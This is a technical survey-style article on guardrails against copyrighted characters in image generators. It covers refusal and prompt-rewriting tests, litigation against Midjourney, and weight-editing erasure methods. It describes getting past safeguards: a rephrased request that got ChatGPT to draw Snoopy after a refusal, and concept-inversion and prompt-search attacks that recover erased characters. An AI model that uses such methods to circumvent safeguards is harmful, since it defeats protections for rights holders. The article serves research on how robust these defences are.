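Titan Image G2 did better because it also refused about two-thirds of the 60-word superhero descriptions. Its occurrence rate on them was 17%, counting refusals. When it did not refuse, it produced the superhero about half the time, which is not far below the rate for FLUX.1-dev. Amazon's protection therefore seems to have come mostly from refusing. Across all categories, Titan refused 29% of the 30-word descriptions and 42% of the 60-word ones, perhaps because a longer description gives a filter more to recognise.

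DALL·E 3 refused only 11% of prompts, but its occurrence rate was as low as those of the strict services. Hoag and colleagues note that OpenAI's documentation for the model lists prompt transformation, or rewriting, as its measure against protected content. Rewriting would reduce the number of recognisable characters without counting as a refusal, so it may explain the result. GPT Image 1, a later OpenAI model, refused somewhat more prompts but still had an occurrence rate of 40%. Hoag and colleagues say that establishing the cause would require comparing results with the guardrails on and off, but no one outside OpenAI can switch them off.

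The services refused prompts about very well-known targets only 1.2 times as often as prompts about lesser-known ones, although the models drew the well-known ones 1.7 times as often. The 1.7 figure may be too high, because the detector is also a model and probably recognises famous characters more easily.

### How far to trust the figures

Two features of the test probably made the services look stricter than they are in ordinary use. The named prompts also gave the target's category and origin, such as "DC Comics", which gives a filter more information to use. A language model wrote the indirect descriptions, and a guardrail that itself uses a language model may recognise model-written text more easily. Hoag and colleagues mention both possibilities.

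The interfaces also reported only that a request had failed content moderation, so some refusals may have been unrelated to intellectual property. Nano Banana returned only an "unknown" error, which the researchers counted as a refusal after some manual checks.

The descriptions, however, were not very good. One prompt gave Wonder Woman, whose hair is black, "long, flowing golden hair". No one ranked the candidates as He and colleagues had, or revised a prompt after looking at the picture. A user who knew what Wonder Woman looked like could presumably improve on a small language model's first attempt. The occurrence rates for indirect descriptions are therefore a poor guide to what a determined user could get.

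The detector's errors make small differences between services hard to interpret, but they are unlikely to explain a gap as large as 14% versus 49%.

Hoag and colleagues also have a conflict of interest. They all work for Sony AI or its parent, Sony Group, and Sony Pictures is among the studios behind the characters that He and colleagues used. A rights holder benefits if the public believes that image services protect characters poorly. Hoag and colleagues say that their results do not assess legal risk or establish whether any model meets its legal obligations. Their interest could have influenced which targets they picked or how strict a detector they chose. It seems less likely to have produced the gap between named and described characters, because they used the same detector on the same services in both cases.

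Refusal by name can also be fragile. In Futurism's *Cartoonishly Evil*, a journalist asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-5, to draw Snoopy. It declined because he is a copyrighted character and offered a beagle inspired by his general look instead. When the journalist slightly reworded the request, still using Snoopy's name, ChatGPT drew him. A simple blocklist would have stopped both requests, so the first refusal evidently came from something else. This is only an anecdote, but it shows that refusing one phrasing of a request does not guarantee refusing another.

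### Do complaints lead to better blocks?

Services change their guardrails, often under pressure from studios, so figures from March 2026 may already be out of date. The best-documented case involves ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big Hollywood studios, sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter in February 2026, according to ETtoday's *生成電影角色引發版權疑慮 字節跳動與好萊塢現達成AI著作權協議* (2026), a Taiwanese report that draws on Reuters. The studios were most worried about Seedance, ByteDance's video model. On August 17 the two sides signed an agreement to strengthen copyright safeguards in Seedance and in the image model Seedream. ByteDance said its newer versions already had stronger protections.

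There is some outside evidence that they did. VN.ai, a startup that checks generative models for copyright violations, published a comparison of fifteen models in October 2026. Seedance 2.5 had improved noticeably since the studios' demands, according to *Midjourney возглавила антирейтинг нейросетей по нарушению авторских прав голливудских студий*, an article in the Russian film publication Фильм Про. But all fifteen models, including Seedance 2.5 and Google's Nano Banana, produced a protected character at least once from prompts that did not name one.

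Фильм Про gives no figures for Seedance's improvement. Even with figures, comparing two versions would not show whether ByteDance had added better filters, changed the training data or built a model that follows descriptions differently. VN.ai also sells the service of looking for such problems, so it has a commercial reason to find them.

Midjourney v8.1 reproduced studios' characters more often than its competitors in the comparison. In a separate test of what it calls brand safety, VN.ai measured how often models put well-known characters into unsuitable scenes, such as violence or drug use. Midjourney did so for 37% of text prompts, and MiniMax H3, a Chinese video model, did so in 55% of cases when it started from an existing image. These percentages can't be compared directly with the occurrence rate in Sony's test, which would also count a harmless picture of Mario.

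The second result points to another gap in name blocking. If users can upload a picture of the character and ask the model to animate it, they don't have to name or describe the character in the prompt. A service that offers this has to recognise the character in the uploaded picture.

Nelson Chu, the founder of VN.ai, says the rates are high because popular characters attract paying users, so a company that blocks them gives up good marketing. He expects standards to rise once some developers adopt stricter ones and the others have to follow. Chu would profit from stricter standards, but his explanation is plausible and would fit the results of Sony's test. Amazon and Runway blocked names almost completely, which suggests that the services with low refusal rates had not tried as hard.

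Less powerful rights holders have to notice the problem for themselves. Axel Scheffler, who illustrated the children's book *The Gruffalo*, saw AI-generated pictures of its monster in Silicon Valley and at Oktoberfest. He may go to court, according to TechRadar's *The Gruffalo's illustrator is 'seriously considering' suing AI companies*, published in November 2026. The article's writer, Benedict Collins, set out to test whether ChatGPT and Gemini would recreate the characters. An informal test like this can show that a service lacks a block, but it is too small to show that one works.

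Some companies license characters instead of blocking them. Disney has reached a licensing agreement with OpenAI, but according to Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman*, the agreement reduces Disney's risk only within OpenAI's own services. Smaller rights holders may lack the leverage to get such a deal. Licensing also rules out a single list of forbidden characters for the whole industry.

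### What the courts have been asked to decide

In early 2024, a Chinese court found an image service liable for generating Ultraman, the Japanese superhero, and awarded damages. He and colleagues cite the ruling, which was an early one of its kind. Because the service was liable for its output, it matters legally whether a provider can keep a particular character out of its pictures.

In the United States, the main case over characters is still undecided. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in a federal court in California on June 11, 2025, in the first case that major Hollywood studios had brought against a generative AI company (Radel-Cormann, 2025, *Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney*, European Audiovisual Observatory). The studios accuse Midjourney of direct infringement, for copying and displaying their characters, and of secondary infringement, for its responsibility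 for infringement by others. One of their examples is a request that asks by name for a film still of Chewbacca, the tall, furry co-pilot from *Star Wars*.

Warner Bros. Discovery also sued Midjourney in September 2025, and the studios sued MiniMax that month. Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) points out that these cases differ from most earlier suits against AI developers, which concerned the use of protected works in training. The studios do complain about training, but they focus on the pictures and videos produced, so it matters whether Midjourney could have prevented them.

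Midjourney already moderates what its users can generate, and the studios argue that a service able to block other unwanted content could also block their characters. The law firm Sterne Kessler writes in *The (Media) Empire Strikes Back* that Midjourney's efforts to prevent improper content and enforce its community standards "backfired". The studios' argument creates an uncomfortable incentive, because a company that moderates nothing gives its opponents less evidence that moderation is possible.

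Midjourney denies infringement. In the reply quoted by *The Hollywood Characters That Could Break Midjourney's AI Magic Spell*, it presents itself as a tool for its users and says that its models had to train on billions of publicly available images to learn how visual concepts correspond to language. It also relies on fair use, the American doctrine that permits some uses of protected works without a licence. If Midjourney is only a tool, responsibility for a picture of Chewbacca lies largely with the person who asked for it. That argument is easier to defend when the user typed the character's name than when the user described a generic plumber and got Mario. Sterne Kessler warns users that a model can produce copyrighted material that the prompt did not specifically request.

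Midjourney also relies on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act in its defence, which Sterne Kessler considers notable. Copyright holders normally use this law to demand that websites remove infringing material, and it protects many online services from liability for what their users upload. Whatever the legal merits of comparing Midjourney to a website, removal is technically harder for an image service. A video site can comply with a notice by deleting a file, but an image service that deletes its existing pictures of a character would still have to recognise every future request that leads to the character to keep it from coming back.

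The March 2026 test supports the studios' feasibility argument well for named requests, since three commercial services refused nearly all of those for characters. It supports the argument much less for indirect descriptions. Amazon's Nova Canvas, which had the lowest overall occurrence rate of the fourteen models, still produced recognisable targets for 9% to 22% of the 60-word and keyword prompts about characters, depending on the type of prompt and character. According to Фильм Про, the litigation against Midjourney was still ongoing in October 2026.

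## How is a character erased from a model's weights?

Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the developer's blocklist or prompt rewriter, so the developer has to change the weights to keep the model from producing Mario. One way is to retrain on filtered data, which took 150,000 hours of graphics-processor time for Stable Diffusion 2.0, according to *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023). The paper instead proposes Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which makes 1,000 small updates to the finished model's weights and needs only the target's name, not pictures.

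### Erased Stable Diffusion

ESD starts from a formula for what the edited model should produce. Let *P*θ*(*x*) be the probability that the original model, with weights *θ**, generates picture *x*, and let *P*θ*(*c*|*x*) be the probability, by the original model's lights, that *x* shows the target *c*. The edited model should follow

$$P_\theta(x)\;\propto\;\frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

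The more clearly a picture shows Mario, the larger the denominator and the rarer the picture becomes. The exponent *η* sets the strength of this effect. Even this ideal doesn't reduce the probability of a Mario picture to zero. At *η* = 1, a picture that is certainly Mario becomes a hundred times rarer relative to one with a 1% chance of being Mario.

A diffusion model doesn't calculate the probability of a picture. Its noise prediction corresponds to the gradient of the log-probability, which is the direction in which a picture would become more probable. So the next step is to take logarithms and gradients. Bayes' rule gives *P*(*c*|*x*) = *P*(*x*|*c*)*P*(*c*)/*P*(*x*), and *P*(*c*) drops out because it doesn't depend on the picture:

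$$\nabla\log P_\theta(x)=\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x)-\eta\,\big[\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x\mid c)-\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x)\big]$$

At any given noise level, the noise prediction is this gradient multiplied by a fixed negative number. Multiplying every term by that number turns the gradients into noise predictions and gives the value that the edited model should learn to predict:

$$\epsilon_{\text{goal}}=\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

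The training loss is the squared distance from that value:

$$L_{\text{ESD}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_{\text{goal}}\rVert^2\right]$$

In each update, the model being edited partly denoises a latent with "Mario" as the prompt. A frozen copy of the original model then predicts the noise twice, once with "Mario" as the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and the training program combines the two predictions into the training target.

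The derivation has two gaps. First, it treats the first formula as holding separately at every noise level, which is only approximately true. Second, the formula describes all the pictures a model might generate, but the loss constrains only what the model does when the prompt is the target's name. It doesn't cover prompts that describe the character without naming him, such as "a plumber with a moustache".

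The goal has the same form as classifier-free guidance with a scale of −*η*. When a user asks for Mario, the edited model predicts roughly what the original would have predicted if the sampler had steered it away from him. The sampler's ordinary guidance then multiplies the effect. At *η* = 1 and a guidance scale of 7.5, the final prediction moves away from Mario by 7.5 times the difference between the original model's predictions for "Mario" and for the empty caption, as long as training has not changed the empty-caption prediction. ESD therefore pushes hard away from Mario even when the user types exactly the word that a negative prompt would contain, a case in which the negative prompt gives no push.

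The developer also has to choose which weights to train. One version, ESD-x, changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters. It removed Van Gogh's style mainly from pictures whose prompts contained his name. The other, ESD-u, changes the remaining layers and erases more broadly. It also removed aspects of his style from pictures in the manner of other artists.

Gandikota and colleagues tested ESD-u on ten kinds of object, with prompts that named the object. A classifier recognised the target in 78.2% of the original model's pictures and 12.6% of the edited models'. Churches were the worst case, at 73.8% before and 54.2% after, because the edit removed distinctive details such as crosses but left the building. That kind of failure might matter less for a character, because a man without Mario's cap, moustache and overalls is no longer Mario, and such a picture may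 be what the provider wanted. Gandikota and colleagues also claimed that users can't circumvent the erasure even with access to the weights, but concept inversion disproved this within months.

### Giving the model something else to draw

ESD's formula moves the model away from the target without specifying what it should draw instead. *All but One* (2023) reports that ESD tends to turn the target into something completely unrelated. In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) have the developer pick a replacement concept, which the edited model learns to draw in place of the target. For example, a request for Grumpy Cat, a cat famous online for its scowl, should give an ordinary cat.

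Write *c* for the target and *r* for the replacement. The method tries to make the edited model's pictures for *c* follow the same distribution as the original model's pictures for *r*. It measures the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\min_\theta\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\theta^*}(x_{0\ldots T}\mid r)\,\big\Vert\,P_\theta(x_{0\ldots T}\mid c)\big)$$

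Here *x*0…T is the whole sequence from pure noise to finished picture. This looks hard to compute, but each denoising step is a bell curve whose width is fixed in advance. The divergence between two such curves depends only on the squared distance between their centres, and the centres depend on the predicted noise. The objective therefore reduces to matching two noise predictions:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[w_t\,\lVert \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,r)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert^2\right]$$

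where *w*t is a weight for each time step. To save memory, Kumari and colleagues let the model under edit supply the prediction for *r* as well, and hold that prediction fixed during each update. They also keep training on ordinary cat pictures with ordinary cat captions, since the phrase "Grumpy Cat" contains "cat" and the edit could otherwise spoil both.

To make the training data, the researchers had ChatGPT write 200 prompts about cats, used the original model to generate 1,000 images from them, and replaced "cat" with "Grumpy Cat" in the captions. The whole process takes about five minutes per target. They also tried training the model to do badly on the target, but this gradually produced noisy images and did more damage to related subjects.

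The method worked on prompts that named the target. But after the researchers erased Van Gogh by replacing him with generic painting, the model still painted *The Starry Night* when the prompt gave the picture's title, which describes his style indirectly. They could erase the title too, but only after someone noticed the problem.

### Calculating the new weights directly

ESD and Ablating Concepts both adjust the weights gradually. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, UCE, that calculates the new weights in one step. UCE changes only two kinds of matrix, both in the cross-attention layers. One turns each piece of the text embedding into a key, which determines which regions of the picture the text affects. The other turns it into a value, which determines what the text contributes there. Since this step is only matrix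 multiplication, the developer can solve for new matrices that give "Mario" the key and value of something else.

The developer supplies a list *E* of targets *c*i, each with a replacement *r*i, and a list *P* of concepts *c*j to preserve. In the three-term form that *Empty SPACE* (2026) describes, the new matrix minimises

$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert Wc_i-W_{\text{old}}r_i\rVert^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W_{\text{old}}c_j\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W-W_{\text{old}}\rVert^2$$

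The first sum sends each target to its replacement's old output, the next keeps the preserved concepts where they were, and the last term penalises any change to the matrix. Because everything is quadratic in *W*, setting the derivative to zero gives a single exact solution:

$$W=\Big(\sum_{E}W_{\text{old}}r_ic_i^{\top}+\sum_{P}W_{\text{old}}c_jc_j^{\top}+\lambda W_{\text{old}}\Big)\Big(\sum_{E}c_ic_i^{\top}+\sum_{P}c_jc_j^{\top}+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}$$

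The edit takes less than a minute. The calculation uses only text embeddings, so the developer doesn't have to generate any images (*Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, 2026).

On the same ten kinds of object, UCE reduced recognition of the target from 78.2% to 2.6%, while ESD-u reduced it to 12.6%. UCE also did less harm to the other nine kinds than ESD-u did.

### A worked edit

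A small example shows what the formula does to a character. Suppose the text encoder produces three perpendicular vectors of length 1: *e*₁ for the name "Mario", *e*₂ for "plumber" and *e*₃ for a description of Mario that doesn't name him. The matrix turns each vector into two numbers. The first measures likeness to Mario, and the second measures likeness to an ordinary plumber. In the original model, the name gives (1, 0), "plumber" gives (0, 1) and the description gives (0.9, 0.1), so the description works almost as well as the name for producing Mario.

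The developer sends *e*₁ to the plumber's output (0, 1), preserves *e*₂ and sets the penalty *λ* to 0.1. Written as three columns, one per input, the left-hand bracket of the solution is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\1&1&0\end{pmatrix}+0.1\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0.9\\0&1&0.1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0&0.09\\1&1.1&0.01\end{pmatrix}$$

The right-hand bracket has 1.1, 1.1 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so inverting it divides the three columns by those numbers.

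| Input | Old output | New output |
|---|---|---|
| Name | (1, 0) | (0.09, 0.91) |
| "Plumber" | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Description | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) |

Prompting with the name now produces a plumber with a trace of Mario, which the penalty leaves behind. Prompting with the description produces exactly what it did before, because the description is on neither list and is therefore subject only to the penalty, which discourages change. A tester who tried only the name and "plumber" would find nearly perfect erasure.

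Real descriptions are rarely at right angles to the name. In this example, the edit shifts each input's output in proportion to the input's overlap with *e*₁. A description that also started at (0.9, 0.1) but had a cosine of 0.5 with the name would end up at about (0.45, 0.55). An edit like this would therefore have the most effect on the descriptions closest to the name. It would leave the more distant ones largely intact, and those also produced characters in He and colleagues' tests.

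The developer could add the description to the list of targets, and its output would fall to about (0.08, 0.92). But the character can be described in endless ways, and many descriptions consist of words the developer wants to preserve. If the same input appeared on both lists, the formula would produce a compromise between erasing and keeping it.

A theorem in *TRACE* (2025) generalizes this limitation. If an edit makes every cross-attention layer treat one word's embedding exactly like another's, the edited model responds to any prompt containing the first word as the original would if the user had typed the second instead. A perfect edit of this kind therefore works like find-and-replace on the prompt, but is built into the weights. This is useful in an open model, because users can't simply switch it off as they can a blocklist. But it has the weaknesses of a word list. For example, "plumber"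 is a natural replacement for "Mario", but He and colleagues got Mario from the words "videogame" and "plumber", so a request for Mario in a video game might still produce him after a perfect edit.

The example is simplified. A text encoder reads the whole prompt, so some of the name's meaning spreads to the embeddings of the words around it, and editing only the name can leave that meaning in place.

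### Erasing many characters at once

A provider that gets one complaint from Nintendo will probably get others. UCE can erase a long list of concepts in a single calculation, but erasing too many damages the model. When Gandikota and colleagues used it to erase artists' styles, the model still worked normally after they erased 100 artists, but image quality collapsed at 500, even though the calculation explicitly preserved the other 500 artists on their list. A few large studios could easily have more than 500 characters between them.

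MACE (Mass Concept Erasure), a 2024 method, is designed for long lists of targets. It first makes a closed-form edit to the cross-attention weights to remove traces of the target from the surrounding words. It then trains a separate LoRA, a small set of additional weights, for each target to reduce attention from the image to the target's name. Finally, it merges all the LoRAs into the model with another closed-form calculation that limits interference between them. Kim and Qi credit MACE with precisely removing up to 100 concepts while using less memory than earlier methods. That is enough to cover one studio's best-known characters, but far fewer than a rights holder might list.

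### What should replace Snoopy?

Ablating Concepts, UCE and MACE all need a replacement concept. "Cat" is an obvious choice for Grumpy Cat, but characters are often harder to replace. For some characters, Kumari and colleagues used a broader category, replacing Snoopy with "dog", Nemo with "fish" and R2-D2 with "robot". But Snoopy walks on two legs and sleeps on the roof of his kennel, so an ordinary dog may not fit the scene that the user described. It is even less clear what should replace Stitch or a Minion. A replacement close to the character fits the scene better but risks looking like the character, while a distant one, such as "toy" or an empty caption, can spoil the rest of the picture.

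Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Erase but Preserve*, avoid the search for a suitable word by learning an embedding *v* that needn't correspond to any word. They want it to produce something with the character's rough outline and none of the character's details, and they train it to minimise a weighted sum of two losses:

$$L_S=\lVert f(\hat x_{c})-f(\hat x_{v})\rVert^2,\qquad L_D=-\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,v)\rVert^2$$

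For *L*S, the model estimates the finished picture twice from a very noisy latent, once with the character's name (*x̂*c) and once with the learned embedding (*x̂*v). The filter *f* blurs both estimates so that only the general layout remains, and the loss is lower when the layouts are similar. For *L*D, training adds moderate noise to a reference picture of the character. Because of the minus sign, the loss falls as *v* becomes worse at predicting that noise, and so less useful for restoring the character's details.

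During generation, the program finds listed terms in the prompt, such as the character's name, and replaces their embeddings with *v*. It does this only after the picture's layout has settled, which in one example happened a little over a quarter of the way through denoising. It also adjusts the embeddings that mark the end of the prompt. Without that adjustment, a detector recognised about twice as many characters, which supports the idea that a name's meaning spreads to other embeddings in the prompt.

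Li and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 80 characters and 100 pictures of each. The vision-language model LLaVA-1.5 recognised the character in 66.9% of the original model's pictures, 11.1% of those made with a negative prompt, and 6.0% of those made with the learned replacement. With BLIP-3 as the detector, the rates were 64.7%, 11.5% and 4.0%. The method also kept more of the original composition than negative prompts did. Swapping the embedding from the first step, instead of waiting for the layout to form, lowered the LLaVA-1.5 rate to 3.0% but changed the rest of the picture much more.

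This main version of the method doesn't change the model's weights at all, so anyone who runs the model can leave it out. But a developer can also use the learned embedding as the replacement concept in a weight edit. Li and colleagues compared it there with general replacements, an empty caption or "toy":

| Method | Recognised with a general replacement | Recognised with the learned replacement |
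|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 36.0% | 13.6% |
| UCE | 9.6% | 7.2% |
| Ablating Concepts | 6.0% | 3.2% |
| MACE | 9.0% | 17.5% |

ESD gained the most from the learned embedding, while MACE got much worse, so a good replacement for one method can be a bad one for another. As published, ESD has no replacement concept, so the embedding presumably took the place of the empty caption in its formula and gave the model something specific to generate instead. Li and colleagues do not explain why MACE got worse. Perhaps a replacement with the character's outline works against a method designed to stop the picture from attending to the character.

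Ablating Concepts with a general replacement matched the main method's 6.0%, but the main method kept the structure of the rest of the picture much closer to the original (a similarity score of 0.467 against 0.268, where 1 means identical).

Mixing the learned embedding with the character's own embedding controls how closely the pictures resemble the character, which could suit a service whose policy allows a distant resemblance. The right mix differs by character. Minnie Mouse became recognisable with only a small share of her original embedding, while Stitch needed much more.

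The main limitation is that the swap happens only when the prompt contains a listed term. If a user describes Mario without naming him, the program finds nothing to replace and the original model runs unchanged. Li and colleagues report no adversarial test. Even on prompts the method was built to catch, 6.0% of pictures, or about 480 in 8,000, still showed a recognisable character.

### Training on more than the name

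A fine-tuning method can also cover more of the ways to ask for a character by training on more varied prompts. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Concept is More Than a Word*, argue that the name is only one of those ways. (This is a different Pham from the one behind concept inversion.) Their Diversified Unlearning puts the target in many contexts and pairs each prompt with one that puts the replacement in the same context. For methods such as ESD, the model trains on twenty sets of prompts like "a photo of Mario fighting" instead of only "Mario".

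The same idea caused UCE to forget too much, because erasing the embedding of a whole sentence also erases other things it describes, such as fighting. For UCE, the researchers instead blended the embedding of the name with related embeddings, such as that of "plumber", giving the name 99.9% of the weight.

They tested five erasure methods on Mario. Three of these, AP, AGE and ACE (Anti-Editing Concept Erasure), are newer fine-tuning methods. ACE is also meant to stop users from adding the target to an existing picture. The vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL rated how closely each picture resembled Mario, and the table gives the average rating as a percentage of the maximum. These ratings measure degree of likeness, so they aren't comparable with the share of pictures in which a detector recognises a character.

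| Method | Trained on the name | With Diversified Unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 21.78 | 26.58 |
| ESD | 16.25 | 13.50 |
| AP | 12.70 | 8.60 |
| AGE | 11.03 | 6.00 |
| ACE | 0.28 | 1.05 |

AGE's score nearly halved and AP's fell by only a third, although the paper reports that both nearly halved. ESD improved slightly, UCE got worse, and ACE's score rose slightly but stayed close to zero.

The test prompts came in five levels of complexity. Four contained Mario's name, and the fifth described his build, clothes and world without naming him. On the fifth level, AP scored 38.13 before diversification and 33.75 after. If each level supplied a fifth of the 1,000 pictures, which the setup suggests, AP's average on the prompts with the name must have fallen from about 6.3 to 2.3. Diversification therefore removed nearly two-thirds of the remaining likeness when the prompt named Mario, and about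 a ninth when it didn't. This makes sense, because the training prompts vary the context but keep the name. Training on descriptions of Mario would target the problem more directly, but the model might also forget how to draw other plumbers.

ACE is the exception. Its average over all five levels was 0.28, so under the same assumption its score on the description was at most 1.4. ACE trains the prediction for the empty caption as well as the prediction for the name, and the sampler uses the empty-caption prediction for every prompt. That could explain how the erasure reached a prompt without the name. This is only one description of one character, but it means that an edit to the weights doesn't have to behave like a word list. It doesn't show whether such methods hold up when someone searches for a way around them, or how they affect other subjects.

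### Newer kinds of model

Most of these experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. Its successors, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, use transformers, the architecture behind language models, and process text and image together instead of bringing the text in through separate cross-attention layers. They also predict a velocity instead of noise.

ESD's formula also works for velocities, because a velocity is a weighted sum of the noise and the noisy latent, and the weights on the two predictions in ESD's goal, 1 + *η* and −*η*, add up to one. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) uses this version of ESD as a baseline. It is less clear which layers to train, because ESD-x was defined by cross-attention layers, which these models don't have in the same form.

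In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) tested UCE on both transformer models and on two sizes of Infinity, an autoregressive model that builds a picture by predicting successively finer versions of it, without denoising steps. They compared UCE with their own method, BLOCK. In all of these designs, a narrow layer carries the text into the image model. BLOCK replaces that layer with a small network that imitates it using a large set of features, only 32 of which are active for any one piece of text. BLOCK then finds the features that the target's name activates and changes them to give the output of an empty prompt.

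The table shows how often a detector still recognised an erased object when the prompt asked for it.

| Model | Unedited | UCE | BLOCK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 94% | 16% | 32% |
| Flux | 95% | 13% | 7% |
| Infinity, 2 billion weights | 96% | 28% | 9% |
| Infinity, 8 billion weights | 96% | 25% | 10% |

UCE still removes most of the objects, but far fewer than the roughly 97% it removed from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The two studies used different objects and detectors, which may explain some of the gap. BLOCK did better on three of the four models but much worse on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

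UCE seems to have done almost nothing to erase artistic styles from Flux. After the edit, 67.4% of the pictures did not show the erased style, but about 68% would have lacked it anyway, since the unedited Flux drew the requested style in only 31.8% of pictures.

Kumar and colleagues did not test characters. Li and colleagues tested them on Z-Image, a recent transformer model, where their learned replacement reduced recognition to 7.9%. That is close to the 6.0% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but the Z-Image result comes from swapping embeddings during generation, without changing the weights.

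None of these experiments included a video model. The formulas should apply to video models that work by denoising, but the character has to stay out of every frame. The prompt-based defences from He and colleagues worked less well on a video model than on image models, so results for single images may not carry over.

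## Can an erased character be recovered without changing the weights?

Anyone who downloads an erased model can bypass the text encoder and supply numbers that no text would produce. Concept inversion, an attack by Pham and colleagues, searches for numbers that make the model draw the target again without further training.

### Inventing a word

The search relies on textual inversion, a technique that other researchers had developed so that users could add their own subjects, such as a particular toy, to a model's vocabulary. The attacker invents a word and gives it a list of numbers *v*, the same kind of list that the text encoder stores for every real word. He then adjusts *v* to minimise

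$$v^*=\arg\min_v\;\mathbb{E}_{z,\epsilon,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_v)\rVert^2\right]$$

where *c*v is the text embedding of a prompt that contains the invented word. This is the loss that trained the model in the first place, except that the weights *θ* now stay fixed and only *v* changes. At each step, the attack adds noise to a picture of the target, has the erased model predict that noise, and changes *v* slightly to improve the prediction. A *v* that makes the predictions accurate should also steer the model toward the target when it starts from pure noise.

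Pham and colleagues used 30 pictures per object and 1,000 steps on one graphics processor. They attacked ESD, UCE, Ablating Concepts, negative prompting and three other erasure methods. Forget-Me-Not reduces the attention from the image to the target's name. Selective Amnesia trains the model to draw a substitute while protecting the weights that matter most for other subjects. Safe Latent Diffusion is a more elaborate form of negative prompting. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased object, averaged over ten objects with 500 pictures each. The original model scored 77.9%.

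| Method | Prompt names the object | After concept inversion |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.2% | 60.1% |
| UCE | 2.9% | 59.4% |
| Ablating Concepts | 0.04% | 45.5% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 3.9% | 44.6% |
| Selective Amnesia | 10.6% | 40.3% |
| Negative prompt | 28.6% | 76.2% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (medium) | 23.0% | 79.5% |

Results for individual objects differed widely from the averages. The attack on Forget-Me-Not recovered parachutes in 93.4% of pictures but churches in none. The attack on ESD did worst on the cassette player, recovering it in 6.2% of pictures, but the original model produced one in only 6.4%, so there was hardly anything more to recover.

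Negative prompting and Safe Latent Diffusion withstood the standard attack, and a developer who had stopped there would have concluded that they worked. Pham and colleagues then adapted the objective to each defence. For negative prompting, they searched for a word whose steered prediction equals the one that ordinary guidance would give for the target. Putting both guidance formulas into that condition and solving for the new word's prediction gives

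$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_v)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)=\Big(2-\frac{1}{s}\Big)\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

At a guidance scale of 7.5, the invented word has to push the picture toward Mario about 1.87 times as hard as the word "Mario" does, which is enough to outweigh the negative prompt. Someone running the model at home could leave the negative prompt out, so the result matters mainly as a warning that a defence can look sound until someone designs an attack for it.

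The attack also recovered recognisable people. For two film actors, the average recognition rate across the seven methods rose from 8% to 67%. Fifty people compared generated pictures with an artist's real work and rated the similarity of style at an average of 1.3 out of 5 for the erased models and 3.7 after the attack. The invented words also worked in prompts that described new scenes, about as well as on the original model. An attacker who recovered Mario this way could therefore expect to generate new pictures of him, not just copies of pictures the attacker already had.

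### Recovered, or taught again?

Pham and colleagues took these results as support for their suspicion that erasure works like an input filter and leaves the model able to draw the erased subject. They also found that the invented words produced the subject in the original Stable Diffusion, and inferred that erasure had only moved the subject to a different place among the embeddings. This fits the worked example of UCE, in which the edit redirected Mario's name but left a description of him alone. But the fact that the words work in both models is weaker evidence than it seems, since a word that simply described the subject well would presumably do the same.

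A more serious objection is that the attack may put the target back. The attacker fits *v* to pictures of the target, so *v* adds some information about the target to the model. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, *v* is a list of only 768 numbers, which is far too few to store 30 pictures but could be enough to combine features the model still has. Suppose an erasure method destroyed everything specific to Mario but left red caps, moustaches and blue overalls intact, as a provider would want. The attacker might still find a *v* that combines those parts into a passable Mario.

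Pham and colleagues ran controls that address this objection, including one with film characters. They searched LAION-5B, the large image collection used to train Stable Diffusion, for pictures similar to four characters. Sonic and Miles Morales appeared many times, Gwen Stacy only a few times and Spider-Man 2099 not at all. Textual inversion on the unedited model worked significantly worse for Gwen Stacy and Spider-Man 2099. This test is fairly demanding because Spider-Man 2099 has a lot in common with the ordinary Spider-Man, whom the model had presumably seen often. In the control with handwritten digits, textual inversion did worse on zero, the missing digit, even though the model had seen plenty of round shapes.

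These controls make it unlikely that the attack taught the models all those objects from scratch. They don't show how much of ESD's 60.1% was newly learned, because Pham and colleagues gave only example pictures for the controls, not recognition rates. Four characters are also a small sample. Mario is probably harder to erase than a French horn, because much of his appearance is made up of ordinary things that the model has to keep.

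The attack failed in a few cases. In those cases, the erased models also drew poorly on prompts unrelated to the target, so the developer had gained robustness by damaging the model.

### Searching for text instead

A hosted service accepts only text, so an invented word doesn't work there. Prompting4Debugging, UnlearnDiffAtk and Ring-A-Bell instead search for text that produces the target. That text needn't be readable or contain the target's name, so a blocklist can miss it.

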